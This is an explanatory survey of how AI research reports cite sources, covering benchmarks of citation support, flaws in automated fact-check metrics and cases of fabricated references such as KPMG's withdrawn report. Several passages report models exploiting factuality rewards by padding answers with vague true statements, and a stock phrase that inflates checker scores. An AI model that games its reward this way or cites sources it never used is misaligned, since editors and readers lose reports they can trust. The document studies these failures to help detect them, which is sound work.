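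*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found a lower rate, about one citation in seven, on questions based on Wikipedia. It also compared a model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no more faithful than the original model, and one was slightly less so.

If a model writes the 1974 date first and then finds a page that confirms it, the order matters little to a reader who only wants to check the date. It matters more to a developer, because a model that writes claims before looking for sources can also write them when no source exists.

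Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then used a retrieval program to attach the closest passage to each sentence. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as answers written from retrieved passages (40.4%). But their citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% for answers written from the passages. The researchers noticed that text written from memory was often correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

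The retrieval program searched for similar text without checking whether that text supported the claim. Given the sentence about the library's impact, it would probably have cited the opening hours or the librarian's remark. Adding citations after writing is more defensible if a checker then tests each one and the pipeline cuts or flags the sentences whose citations fail.

### Working links and unsupported claims

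In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested citations on the live web. They ran 14 models in a research agent on what they describe as 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program extracted every citation and the sentences it appeared to cover, then fetched the cited page. Each claim and citation pair received a 0 or 1 for whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether the page supported the claim's facts. A model judge gave the last two scores.

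| Model | Questions with a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
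| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

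For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

The number of questions per model is uncertain. Every figure in the first column is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which fits 30 questions, and several of the figures would be impossible with 130. If the number was 30, Pixtral Large's scores come from only five reports.

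Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The drop was 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The reported average drop of 42% is also in percentage points. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Links and relevance stayed above 92% for both models.

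Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which would fit the evidence that models lose accuracy on longer inputs. But a model that searches more may also write more claims, and more specific ones, which are harder to support. The researchers don't say how many citations they checked at each limit. The scores at two calls, where both declines start, could be based on as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude.

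The two tables are also not quite consistent, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% in the main comparison, lower than at any limit in the second experiment. The two tests may have used different questions or settings. The downward trend is probably real for these two models, but its size is uncertain.

### How the scoring rules affect the result

Several of Onweller and colleagues' rules could make support look lower than it was. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say how much the support judge was given. If the same limit applied, a claim from the middle of a long report would have counted as unsupported. This could also partly explain the decline with more searching, if the extra searches led to longer documents.

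The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose the library report read, "The longer hours have helped residents with varied schedules. Branches stay open until midnight," and cited note 2 at the end. The program would test note 2 against both sentences. This catches the claim about helping residents, but it also marks down a citation that the model may have meant only for the hours. For their main results, Zhang and colleagues use a narrower rule, under which a citation covers only the nearest claim before it.

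The program tested each citation separately, so, like Rasheed and colleagues' soundness measure, it penalized claims that need two sources. Under this rule, one of the five citations in the four library sentences scored earlier is supported, or 20%, compared with 60% for the same sentences under ALCE's rule.

Finally, the judge gave the same score, 0, to claims that the page contradicted, didn't contain or left uncertain. A test of support should count absent evidence as a failure, because otherwise it would miss evidence-free elaboration. But Onweller and colleagues call the result "factual accuracy", which suggests that the failed claims were false, when many could be true. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the quotations contradicted only 2 of about 7,000 claims.

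A lenient judge could also make support look higher than it is. Onweller and colleagues reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

### An earlier audit of public tools

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools. They had a judge compare every statement in an answer with every source the tool listed, whether or not the statement cited it. This let them calculate:

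unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all pairs in which a listed source supports a statement

The library's noise sentence would count as supported here if note 6 were in the list of sources, even though the sentence cites nothing. The missing citation would lower thoroughness instead.

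GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported and a citation accuracy of 79.1%. The deep research tools from You.com, Microsoft and Google left between 54% and 90% of relevant statements unsupported. Perplexity's tool left 97.5% unsupported, yet its citation accuracy was 58.0%.

Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. But only about seven of the statements were relevant, and almost none of those had support. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant, a category meant for remarks such as "That's a great question!"

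There are smaller inconsistencies too. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the discussion. The summary gives a range of 40% to 80% across systems, but GPT-5's ordinary search mode scored 31.4%.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' measure of citation accuracy is the closest comparison with Onweller and colleagues' results. It was 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode, compared with 47.7% for GPT-5.4 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2 in Onweller and colleagues' later study. This doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested a finished product, excluded pages they couldn't read and asked different questions.

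### Measurements from late 2026

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from nine systems, including ChatGPT Deep Research running on GPT-6. Its judge can trigger a check of an important claim against its source, but the results feed into broader scores for report quality. The benchmark therefore doesn't report what share of GPT-6's citations support the claims they are attached to.

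Hirsch and colleagues measured the citation recall of three leading open-source research systems on 20 tasks. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, ModelScope's MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. The researchers also sorted the errors into hallucinations, which are sentences that the writing agent's own inputs don't fully support, and missing or incomplete citations.

Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's errors, 11% of MS-Agent's and 95% of TrajectoryKit's. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates suggests that roughly 13% of AI-Q's sentences were hallucinations, as were 8% of MS-Agent's and 88% of TrajectoryKit's. These estimates are rough because one sentence can produce several errors, but they suggest that MS-Agent may have hallucinated less than AI-Q despite having half its citation recall. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original sources.

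Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised its recall by about five points in a larger test. One replaced the research agents' notes with extracts from the sources, and the other told the main agent not to use uncited information. The standard errors were three to four points, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues tested some newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. The models answered 222 clinical questions using sections of medical guidelines and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The table shows results for five of the 14 models. Its last column also counts claims whose missing evidence a model judge found elsewhere in the supplied sections.

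| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after a wider search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

When Claude Opus 5's claims fell short, they usually included a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, the model wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended the aspirin and included no start time. The wider search shows that many such details came from the guidelines and that the model had quoted too little. When Zhang and colleagues told models to quote evidence for every point in a claim, support improved for most models.

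GPT-5 Mini did best of the 14 models in this test, although it had the lowest citation support of the 11 commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' study. Quoting from a few supplied sections is a different task from searching the web and writing a report, so a publisher should test a model on the kind of work it will use the model for.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions so that the guidelines contained the answers, and they expect models to do worse when the evidence is missing. Their test therefore doesn't measure how often a model would fill a gap like the one in the library notes.

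## Why generic sentences pass automated fact checks

A report can get full marks from an automated check even when many of its sentences have no evidence behind them. Suppose the library report has 20 sentences. Twelve state facts from the notes, and each cites one note that supports it. The other eight are generic and uncited, such as "The longer hours have helped make the library more accessible to residents with varied schedules" and "Libraries play a vital role in their communities". If each sentence counts as one claim, four measures give these scores:

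| Measure | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation precision | 12 citations that hold up ÷ 12 citations | 100% |
| Factual precision, if the checker drops generic sentences | 12 ÷ 12 | 100% |
| Factual precision against the open web | 20 ÷ 20 | 100% |
| Support from the notes | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |

The third row depends on the checker finding web pages that agree with all eight generic sentences. That is likely for remarks about libraries in general and less certain for remarks about this trial. Citation recall, as Gao and colleagues define it, would also be 60%, because its denominator includes all the sentences.

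### How a sentence avoids the check

Citation precision ignores any sentence without a citation. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones in biographies from the search tool Perplexity. Checking only the citations would have skipped nearly two-thirds of the sentences.

Other checkers drop generic sentences when they extract claims. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes an extractor that keeps only verifiable claims about events and states, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. This is sensible for fact-checking, but the extractor could easily treat "Libraries play a vital role in their communities" as an opinion and drop it. The sentence would then have no effect on the final score, which covers only the remaining claims.

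Extractors differ greatly in what they drop. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson compared several of them with human labels. VeriScore's extractor found a claim in only 67.8% of the sentences that annotators had labeled as containing one. Two others found a claim in more than 99% of those sentences, but also in over 90% of the sentences without one. The researchers' own extractor, Claimify, did much better overall, finding a claim in 93.9% of the sentences that contained one and about 12% of those that didn't.

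Even a good extractor can remove the part an editor needs to see. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that John emphasized the support he had received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The ending could be John's point or the writer's interpretation. If the context doesn't make clear which it is, Claimify discards the whole sentence. If the ending is clearly the writer's, Claimify should keep only the part about John. Evidence-free elaboration often takes this form, as in "Branches stay open until midnight, highlighting the council's commitment to access". The fact checker would then check the opening hours but not the commitment.

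A checker with web access tests whether a claim is true, not whether the pipeline had evidence for it. The more general the claim, the easier it is to find a page that supports it.

A nearby citation can also hide a generic sentence. Onweller and colleagues' program applied a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. A strict judge would then compare the impact sentence with the opening hours and fail it. A lenient judge might pass it because longer hours are related to access. A reader who sees a link at the end of the paragraph might also assume that it supports the sentence.

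### FActScore and equal weights

Many of these checkers follow a method that Min and colleagues introduced as FActScore. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every fact against a chosen source:

FActScore = average over all responses of (atomic facts the source supports ÷ all atomic facts in the response)

Min and colleagues had annotators score model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, excluding responses in which the model declined to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. The researchers also built an automated version of the scoring, and its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

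Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every fact the same weight and measures precision but not recall. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out uncertain claims. The researchers chose biographies partly because these contain specific rather than vague facts, so they designed the score for text in which generic sentences should be rare.

When a generic sentence did turn up, checking it against a fixed source helped catch it. Perplexity wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities over the years. Annotators marked this unsupported because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it. A checker searching the whole web might well have found a donation.

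The human annotators could also label a fact irrelevant, which lowered the score. For Perplexity, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", and the reported score of 71.5% is 64.9 ÷ (64.9 + 11.1 + 14.8). The automated version checks only whether each fact is true, so a true but irrelevant fact raises the score.

Min and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge the facts without any source. It rated InstructGPT's biographies at 82.1%, almost double the score human annotators gave. A judge without evidence seems to accept much of what sounds plausible, and generic sentences nearly always sound plausible.

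### Scoring 83% by saying nothing

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that this kind of scoring can fail badly. They wrote sample biographies in two deliberately poor styles. One used statements true of anybody, such as "Song Kang has a name". The other repeated one easy fact in different words, such as an actor coming from New Zealand. They had the model Mistral 7B produce many more texts in each style, then trained Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 to write that way.

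| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, true of anybody | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, true of anybody | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

GPT-2 text that contained almost no information scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. GPT-2 did badly at repetition, probably because a model has to produce a true fact before it can repeat it. Checking against web search results did not solve the problem. On SAFE, a checker that does this, Mistral's score rose from 61.7% for ordinary biographies to 84.8% for statements true of anybody.

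Padding can even hide errors. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added uninformative sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, CORE, comes between splitting and checking. It selects a set of claims under two constraints: no selected claim may imply another, and a minimum share must follow from the text they came from. Among the sets that qualify, it chooses the one with the highest total weight. The weight of a claim c is

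w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject of that kind. For biographies, the list includes "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A model estimates the probability of the claim given each statement in turn, and CORE uses the lowest resulting weight. It also drops any claim that simply follows from a statement on the list. The final score is the ordinary share of selected claims that the source supports.

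### Weighting two library claims

For the library report, H might contain "The trial changed a public service" and "The trial affected some residents". Here are the weights for two claims, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Claim | Probability given H | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The council set aside £240,000 for staff and security" | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| "The longer hours have helped make the library more accessible" | 0.9 | 0.11 |

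The specific claim weighs more than 60 times as much as the generic one. But CORE would probably still select the generic claim, because a probability of 0.9 doesn't mean the claim is implied. Once selected, it counts as much as any other claim. A developer could exclude it by adding "The trial made the library more accessible to somebody" to H, which the method allows.

Excluding generic sentences from the check would be a mistake for an editor. If CORE removed all eight generic sentences from the 20-sentence report, the share of sentences supported by the notes would rise from 60% (12 of 20) to 100% (12 of 12). Weighting the sentences instead of removing any has almost the same effect. If the 12 supported sentences each weigh 6.9 and the eight generic ones each weigh 0.11, the weighted support is 82.8 ÷ 83.7, or 99%.

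CORE stops a model from gaining points through filler, as people comparing models need it to. But an editor needs to know that eight sentences have no evidence, so a low weight should flag a sentence for review and never reduce its effect on the score.

### Stock phrases and training rewards

Some checkers give higher scores for words that make no claim. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. On four checkers that score from 0 to 1, the phrase alone scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did.

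One of the four was MiniCheck, the small model that Fischer and colleagues use to check answers in Munin. In an example the researchers chose for its large change in score, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory" and 0.49 to the same claim followed by the stock phrase.

A judge based on GPT-4o mini was barely affected, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles altered to contradict well-known facts. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a false one that matched the article. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. The 3.1% rate is low, but a generic sentence is the kind of statement a judge can accept as true without the source, so this error could favour elaboration.

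Models learn to exploit these weaknesses if developers use the scores as training rewards. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for precision and detail improved both measures, yet the trained model's answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's. General, true statements with little bearing on the question had inflated the scores. Rewarding relevance together with precision raised the win rate to 54.4%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that a model trained on VeriScore tended to write more superficial descriptions, although this finding is based on reading examples.

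In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five training methods meant to improve accuracy. With one method, 36% of the generated biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the request. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Filler may therefore account for part of a high precision score even when nobody tried to game it.

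### Newer measures of specificity and coverage

Changing the subject of a sentence to see whether it still fits now has a numerical version. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure a claim's information by how many other subjects it would also fit:

I(c) = 1 − log(number of subjects the claim fits) ÷ log(number of subjects of that type)

The counts are estimates from Wikidata, a public database that lists 12,352,844 people, 20,313 of them born in London. "Born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, and "X is a person" fits everyone and scores 0. No database lists the effects of library trials, so a pipeline would have to estimate the counts for the impact sentence. A rough estimate would be enough, since most trials of longer hours could be described as improving access.

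Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, call a sentence vacuous if a checker accepts it with only the question as evidence, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, 21.5% of the sentences by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, were vacuous before further training. The researchers then trained it to maximize supported sentences, with a penalty for copying from its sources. The vacuous share rose to 67.4%, but the model also refused to answer 64.5% of the questions, and some of the vacuous sentences may have come from those refusals.

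This test would probably catch "The longer hours have made the library more accessible" if the request mentioned longer hours. It would miss a generic sentence that adds a claim the request doesn't imply, such as a benefit to local businesses.

Coverage measures detect what a text leaves out. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers to 6,733 questions and had a model remove the most important piece of information from each. On open-ended questions, the average FActScore barely changed, going from 83.62% to 83.58%. Coverage was much more sensitive. On questions with a single answer, the share of vital facts the responses covered fell from 52% to 27%.

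However, Wanner and colleagues draw up their list of vital facts from source documents. If no source gives visitor numbers for the library trial, the list won't include them, and a report without them could still have perfect coverage. To find such gaps, a pipeline should also check the report against the questions in its outline.

Researchers disagree about which claims deserve the most weight. CORE favours surprising claims, while Wanner and colleagues favour claims that matter to the question. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a claim more weight the more often a group of strong models mentions it. The library's impact sentence would get a low weight from CORE. It could get a high one from Wanner and colleagues because it addresses whether the trial worked, and from *MAD-Fact* because other models might well write the same thing. Importance is probably an editor's best guide to what to check first,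 because an unsupported sentence about whether the trial worked can do more harm than one about libraries in general.

The choice of evidence also affects what these measures find. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) checked long answers from six models against a limited set of retrieved documents and separated contradicted claims from those that merely lacked support. Unsupported claims were the largest group for every model on all three datasets. The models wrote from memory and the search may have missed relevant pages, so the result doesn't show that most of the claims were wrong. A checker should report contradicted and unsupported claims separately so that an editor can tell a wrong closing time from a claim that the notes never mention.

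### A procedure for finding generic additions

These parts can be combined into a procedure with five steps:

1. Account for every sentence. Ordinary code numbers the sentences and headings, and each one gets a status: supported by the notes, supported by the rest of its paragraph, common knowledge, no claim, or unsupported. If a claim extractor drops a sentence, the sentence goes on a list for the editor.
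2. Check each claim against the notes and not the web. The checker sees all the notes, and a sentence gets no credit for being near a citation. Claims that the notes contradict go on a separate list from claims that they don't mention.
3. Weight the unsupported claims by how informative they are. A low weight marks a claim as generic but does not excuse it.
4. Swap in another subject. If a sentence about the library would fit a museum or a swimming pool equally well, it probably owes little to the notes.
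5. Remove a note, draft the text again and see whether the sentence changes. Wording varies between runs, so the comparison should look at meaning and cover several drafts.

Only step 2 tests whether a claim has support. The later steps help the editor choose a repair. Suppose the draft says "Evening visits rose by 18% in the first month", but no note supports it. Step 2 flags both this sentence and the generic one, and steps 3 and 4 distinguish them. The specific figure is worth searching for because a page may confirm it. A search for the generic sentence would mostly return other generic sentences, so the editor should cut it or state what is missing.

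Step 5 needs the most careful interpretation. If the impact sentence remains when the pipeline redrafts without the note on opening hours, that note wasn't necessary for it, though a well-supported sentence can also remain because a second note contains the same fact. If the sentence is missing from the new draft, the note may have prompted it without supporting it. Redrafting takes more work than the other steps, so it makes sense only for sentences that are both important and doubtful.

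| Step | What researchers have tested | What is a proposal here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account for every sentence | Citation recall over all sentences; how many claims extractors miss | Giving every sentence a status and keeping a list of dropped ones |
| Check against the notes | Entailment models and model judges with fixed sources | Treating the web only as a place to find new notes |
| Weight by informativeness | CORE's protection against filler in scores | Using low weights to sort unsupported claims |
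| Swap the subject | Goren and colleagues' measure, on biographies and questions about specific subjects | Using the swap as an editor's test on reports |
| Remove a note | A related test by Pham and colleagues, which withholds all the passages from the checker | Redrafting without one note to diagnose a sentence |

The combined procedure is also a proposal, so its error rate on real reports is unknown. A publisher could estimate it by planting generic sentences in reports that people have already checked and counting how many the procedure finds. The publisher would need to count false alarms too, because editors may stop reading a list of mostly harmless sentences.

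### When a general sentence is honest

This procedure should not remove useful general sentences, such as a topic sentence that describes the trial as small, because the first step accepts support from the rest of the paragraph and no later step can reject a sentence for being general.

A more serious objection is that vagueness can be an honest response to uncertainty. Goren and colleagues argue this using the example of Google's Bard, which said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. If Bard had not claimed the pictures were the first, its statement would have been true and still informative.

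Their method splits a draft into claims and prompts the model to rate its confidence in each. For an uncertain claim, the model writes a series of less specific versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. The researchers tested this on five models and compared it with deleting uncertain claims. When both methods kept similar amounts of information, theirs had an average error rate about 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on questions about other subjects. In a separate comparison, people and model judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals.

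This is good evidence that a less specific text can be more reliable and still be useful. If a note gives an uncertain figure of about 4,000 evening visits, "thousands of evening visits" is a reasonable way to report it, because it keeps the part of the evidence that the writer trusts.

The library notes contain nothing comparable on impact. A model could weaken "Evening visits rose by 18%" to "Evening visits rose" and then to "The longer hours helped residents". Each version is more likely to be true than the last, but the notes support none of them. The first version they would support is "Two branches stayed open later", which is not about impact.

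Goren and colleagues' threshold depends on the model's confidence, and a model may assign high confidence to a general claim such as "longer hours help somebody," so a pipeline using this method would also need to check each general version against the notes. Goren and colleagues advise against treating the less specific claims as verified facts. For high-stakes uses, they also recommend telling readers where a system has made a claim less specific, since the wording alone doesn't show whether it replaced a more precise claim.

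## Why human and machine editors miss unsupported text

An editor reviewing a draft for coherence checks whether the text is clear, consistent and complete, and whether each section covers the topic in its heading. An editor reviewing for support checks whether the source notes give a reason to accept each claim. The library report's impact sentence does well on coherence because it is clear, contradicts nothing, and fills a section that would otherwise be empty.

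An editor who has only the draft can't tell whether its claims are supported. Imagine two pipelines that produce the same library report, word for word. One had a survey in its notes, in which shift workers said that the late hours let them use the library. The other had only the six notes. The impact sentence is supported only in the first case, but nobody could tell that from the text. An experienced editor might suspect the sentence because it is vague, and a librarian might know whether such trials usually help, but both would have to look beyond the draft to find out whether the evidence exists.

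Editing for coherence can also make the problem worse. If the draft jumps from opening hours to impact, an editor might join the two with "as a result", which adds a causal claim that the notes don't support either.

### A KPMG report and its 45 references

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, which described how companies around the world use AI to serve customers. KPMG withdrew it in 2026 after an investigation by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations. GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding errors, since its *Chasing the Hallucinations* invites readers to try the citation checker used in the investigation.

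According to GPTZero, five of the 45 references pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 resembled real sources but had altered titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to match with confidence. GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the case studies that cited them. Combining its two lists gives this table:

| Verdict on the reference | Source supports the case study | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
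| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total (33) | 12 | 7 | 14 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its case study, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero flagged as hallucinated. The numbers are small, but they suggest that checking whether a reference is correct is a poor way to tell whether it supports the text.

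The case study on Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, shows what a reference check can miss. KPMG wrote that Verbund was using AI agents for real-time analytics, and described them managing smart appliances and electric vehicles. The closest match for the reference is a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit investing in the Swedish start-up Qurrent. It doesn't mention AI agents, appliances or electric vehicles. In another case study, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" in the source were people. Both case studies could pass a review for coherence, but a reviewer who opened the sources would have had a good chance of catching the problem.

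Some of GPTZero's verdicts are debatable. It marked one source down to partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but quality is a separate issue from support. Still, its findings have some outside confirmation. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* reports that UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's accounts of their AI use were wrong. The sources cited for all four are among the 14 that GPTZero judged not to support the text. UBS's reference was also one of the five that GPTZero accepted as accurate.

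KPMG responded that it was investigating and that it expects its staff to validate content and sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement remains unconfirmed. Nobody outside the firm has seen the notes behind the report, so outsiders can't tell how many of the unsupported claims were evidence-free elaboration and how many came from sources that KPMG didn't cite.

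### Counting references that do not exist

South Africa's draft national AI policy had a flaw that was easier to prove, because several of the academic journals it cited were fictitious. Cabinet approved the draft in two steps, on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. The news site News24 then discovered the fictitious journals, ITWeb reported. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, announced the policy's withdrawal that month. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes his explanation that AI-generated citations had most plausibly ended up in the text.

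The Next Web reports that at least six of the policy's 67 citations were fabricated. That was enough to bring down the policy, but the count doesn't show whether the remaining citations support the sentences that cite them, or how many sentences have no evidence.

Counts of invented references in research papers have the same limitation, but they show how often ordinary review misses a fault that a search could expose. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references and estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations in submissions to the preprint site arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after publication. If reviewers miss references that don't exist, they probably also miss unsupported sentences, which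 take longer to check.

Most affected papers contain only a few bad references among many good ones, so a reviewer who checks a handful and finds them all real has only weak evidence about the rest.

Other counts also show an increase:

- A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.
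- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them were at the most recent conference.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers on computing education. The researchers started with 464 candidates and kept only those they could confirm by hand.

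Estimates differ widely even for this easily checked fault. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 such citations spanning more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, a large archive of mostly biomedical articles. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a count of cases found, and the second is an estimate of how far the number of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models.

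Some of the research also depends on data from companies that sell detection tools. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, using a list that GPTZero published.

None of these counts measures how often publishers print generic unsupported text. Scandals over-represent invented references because they are easier to prove. A publisher that checks only for invented references could still print a report like KPMG's, whose sources are mostly real but often don't support the text.

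### Wikipedia's rules

In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a speedy-deletion rule that also depends on visible signs. It lets administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if a language model evidently wrote it and nobody reviewed it. Signs include remarks addressed to the model's user and references that don't exist. A fluent article that cites real but irrelevant sources may show neither sign, so an editor would have to challenge its claims in the ordinary way.

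In March 2026, Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate article text. The exceptions are translation and basic copyediting of an editor's own writing, provided that the model adds no content of its own. That condition matters because a model can introduce new claims while editing for style. Under the ban, editors who can show that a model wrote a passage don't have to disprove it sentence by sentence. But identifying AI text doesn't show whether its claims are supported, and people also write unsupported sentences.

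### Situation reports that looked complete

Model judges have a similar problem when they see only a finished text. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) compared AI drafts with professional situation reports, the bulletins that humanitarian organizations publish to coordinate disaster response. Two DeepSeek models wrote the drafts from English-language Twitter posts about five disasters.

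Kumar identified 15 types of information in professional reports, such as casualties, funding and access to the affected area. A model judge scored each type as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and a report's completeness was the average of these scores. A report with 11 types present, three partial and one absent would score (11 + 1.5) ÷ 15 = 0.83.

On Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 and professional reports averaged 0.821. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a second judge scored the professional reports higher. Still, the AI drafts covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional reports did.

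Their figures were much less complete. Kumar used software to compare the numbers in each draft with official reports from the same day and with that day's posts:

| Disaster | Official figures that appear in the draft | Official casualty figures that appear in the draft | Draft figures that appear in the posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclone Idai | 11.0% | 33.0% | 85.4% |
| Hurricane Irma | 5.4% | 52.1% | 90.1% |
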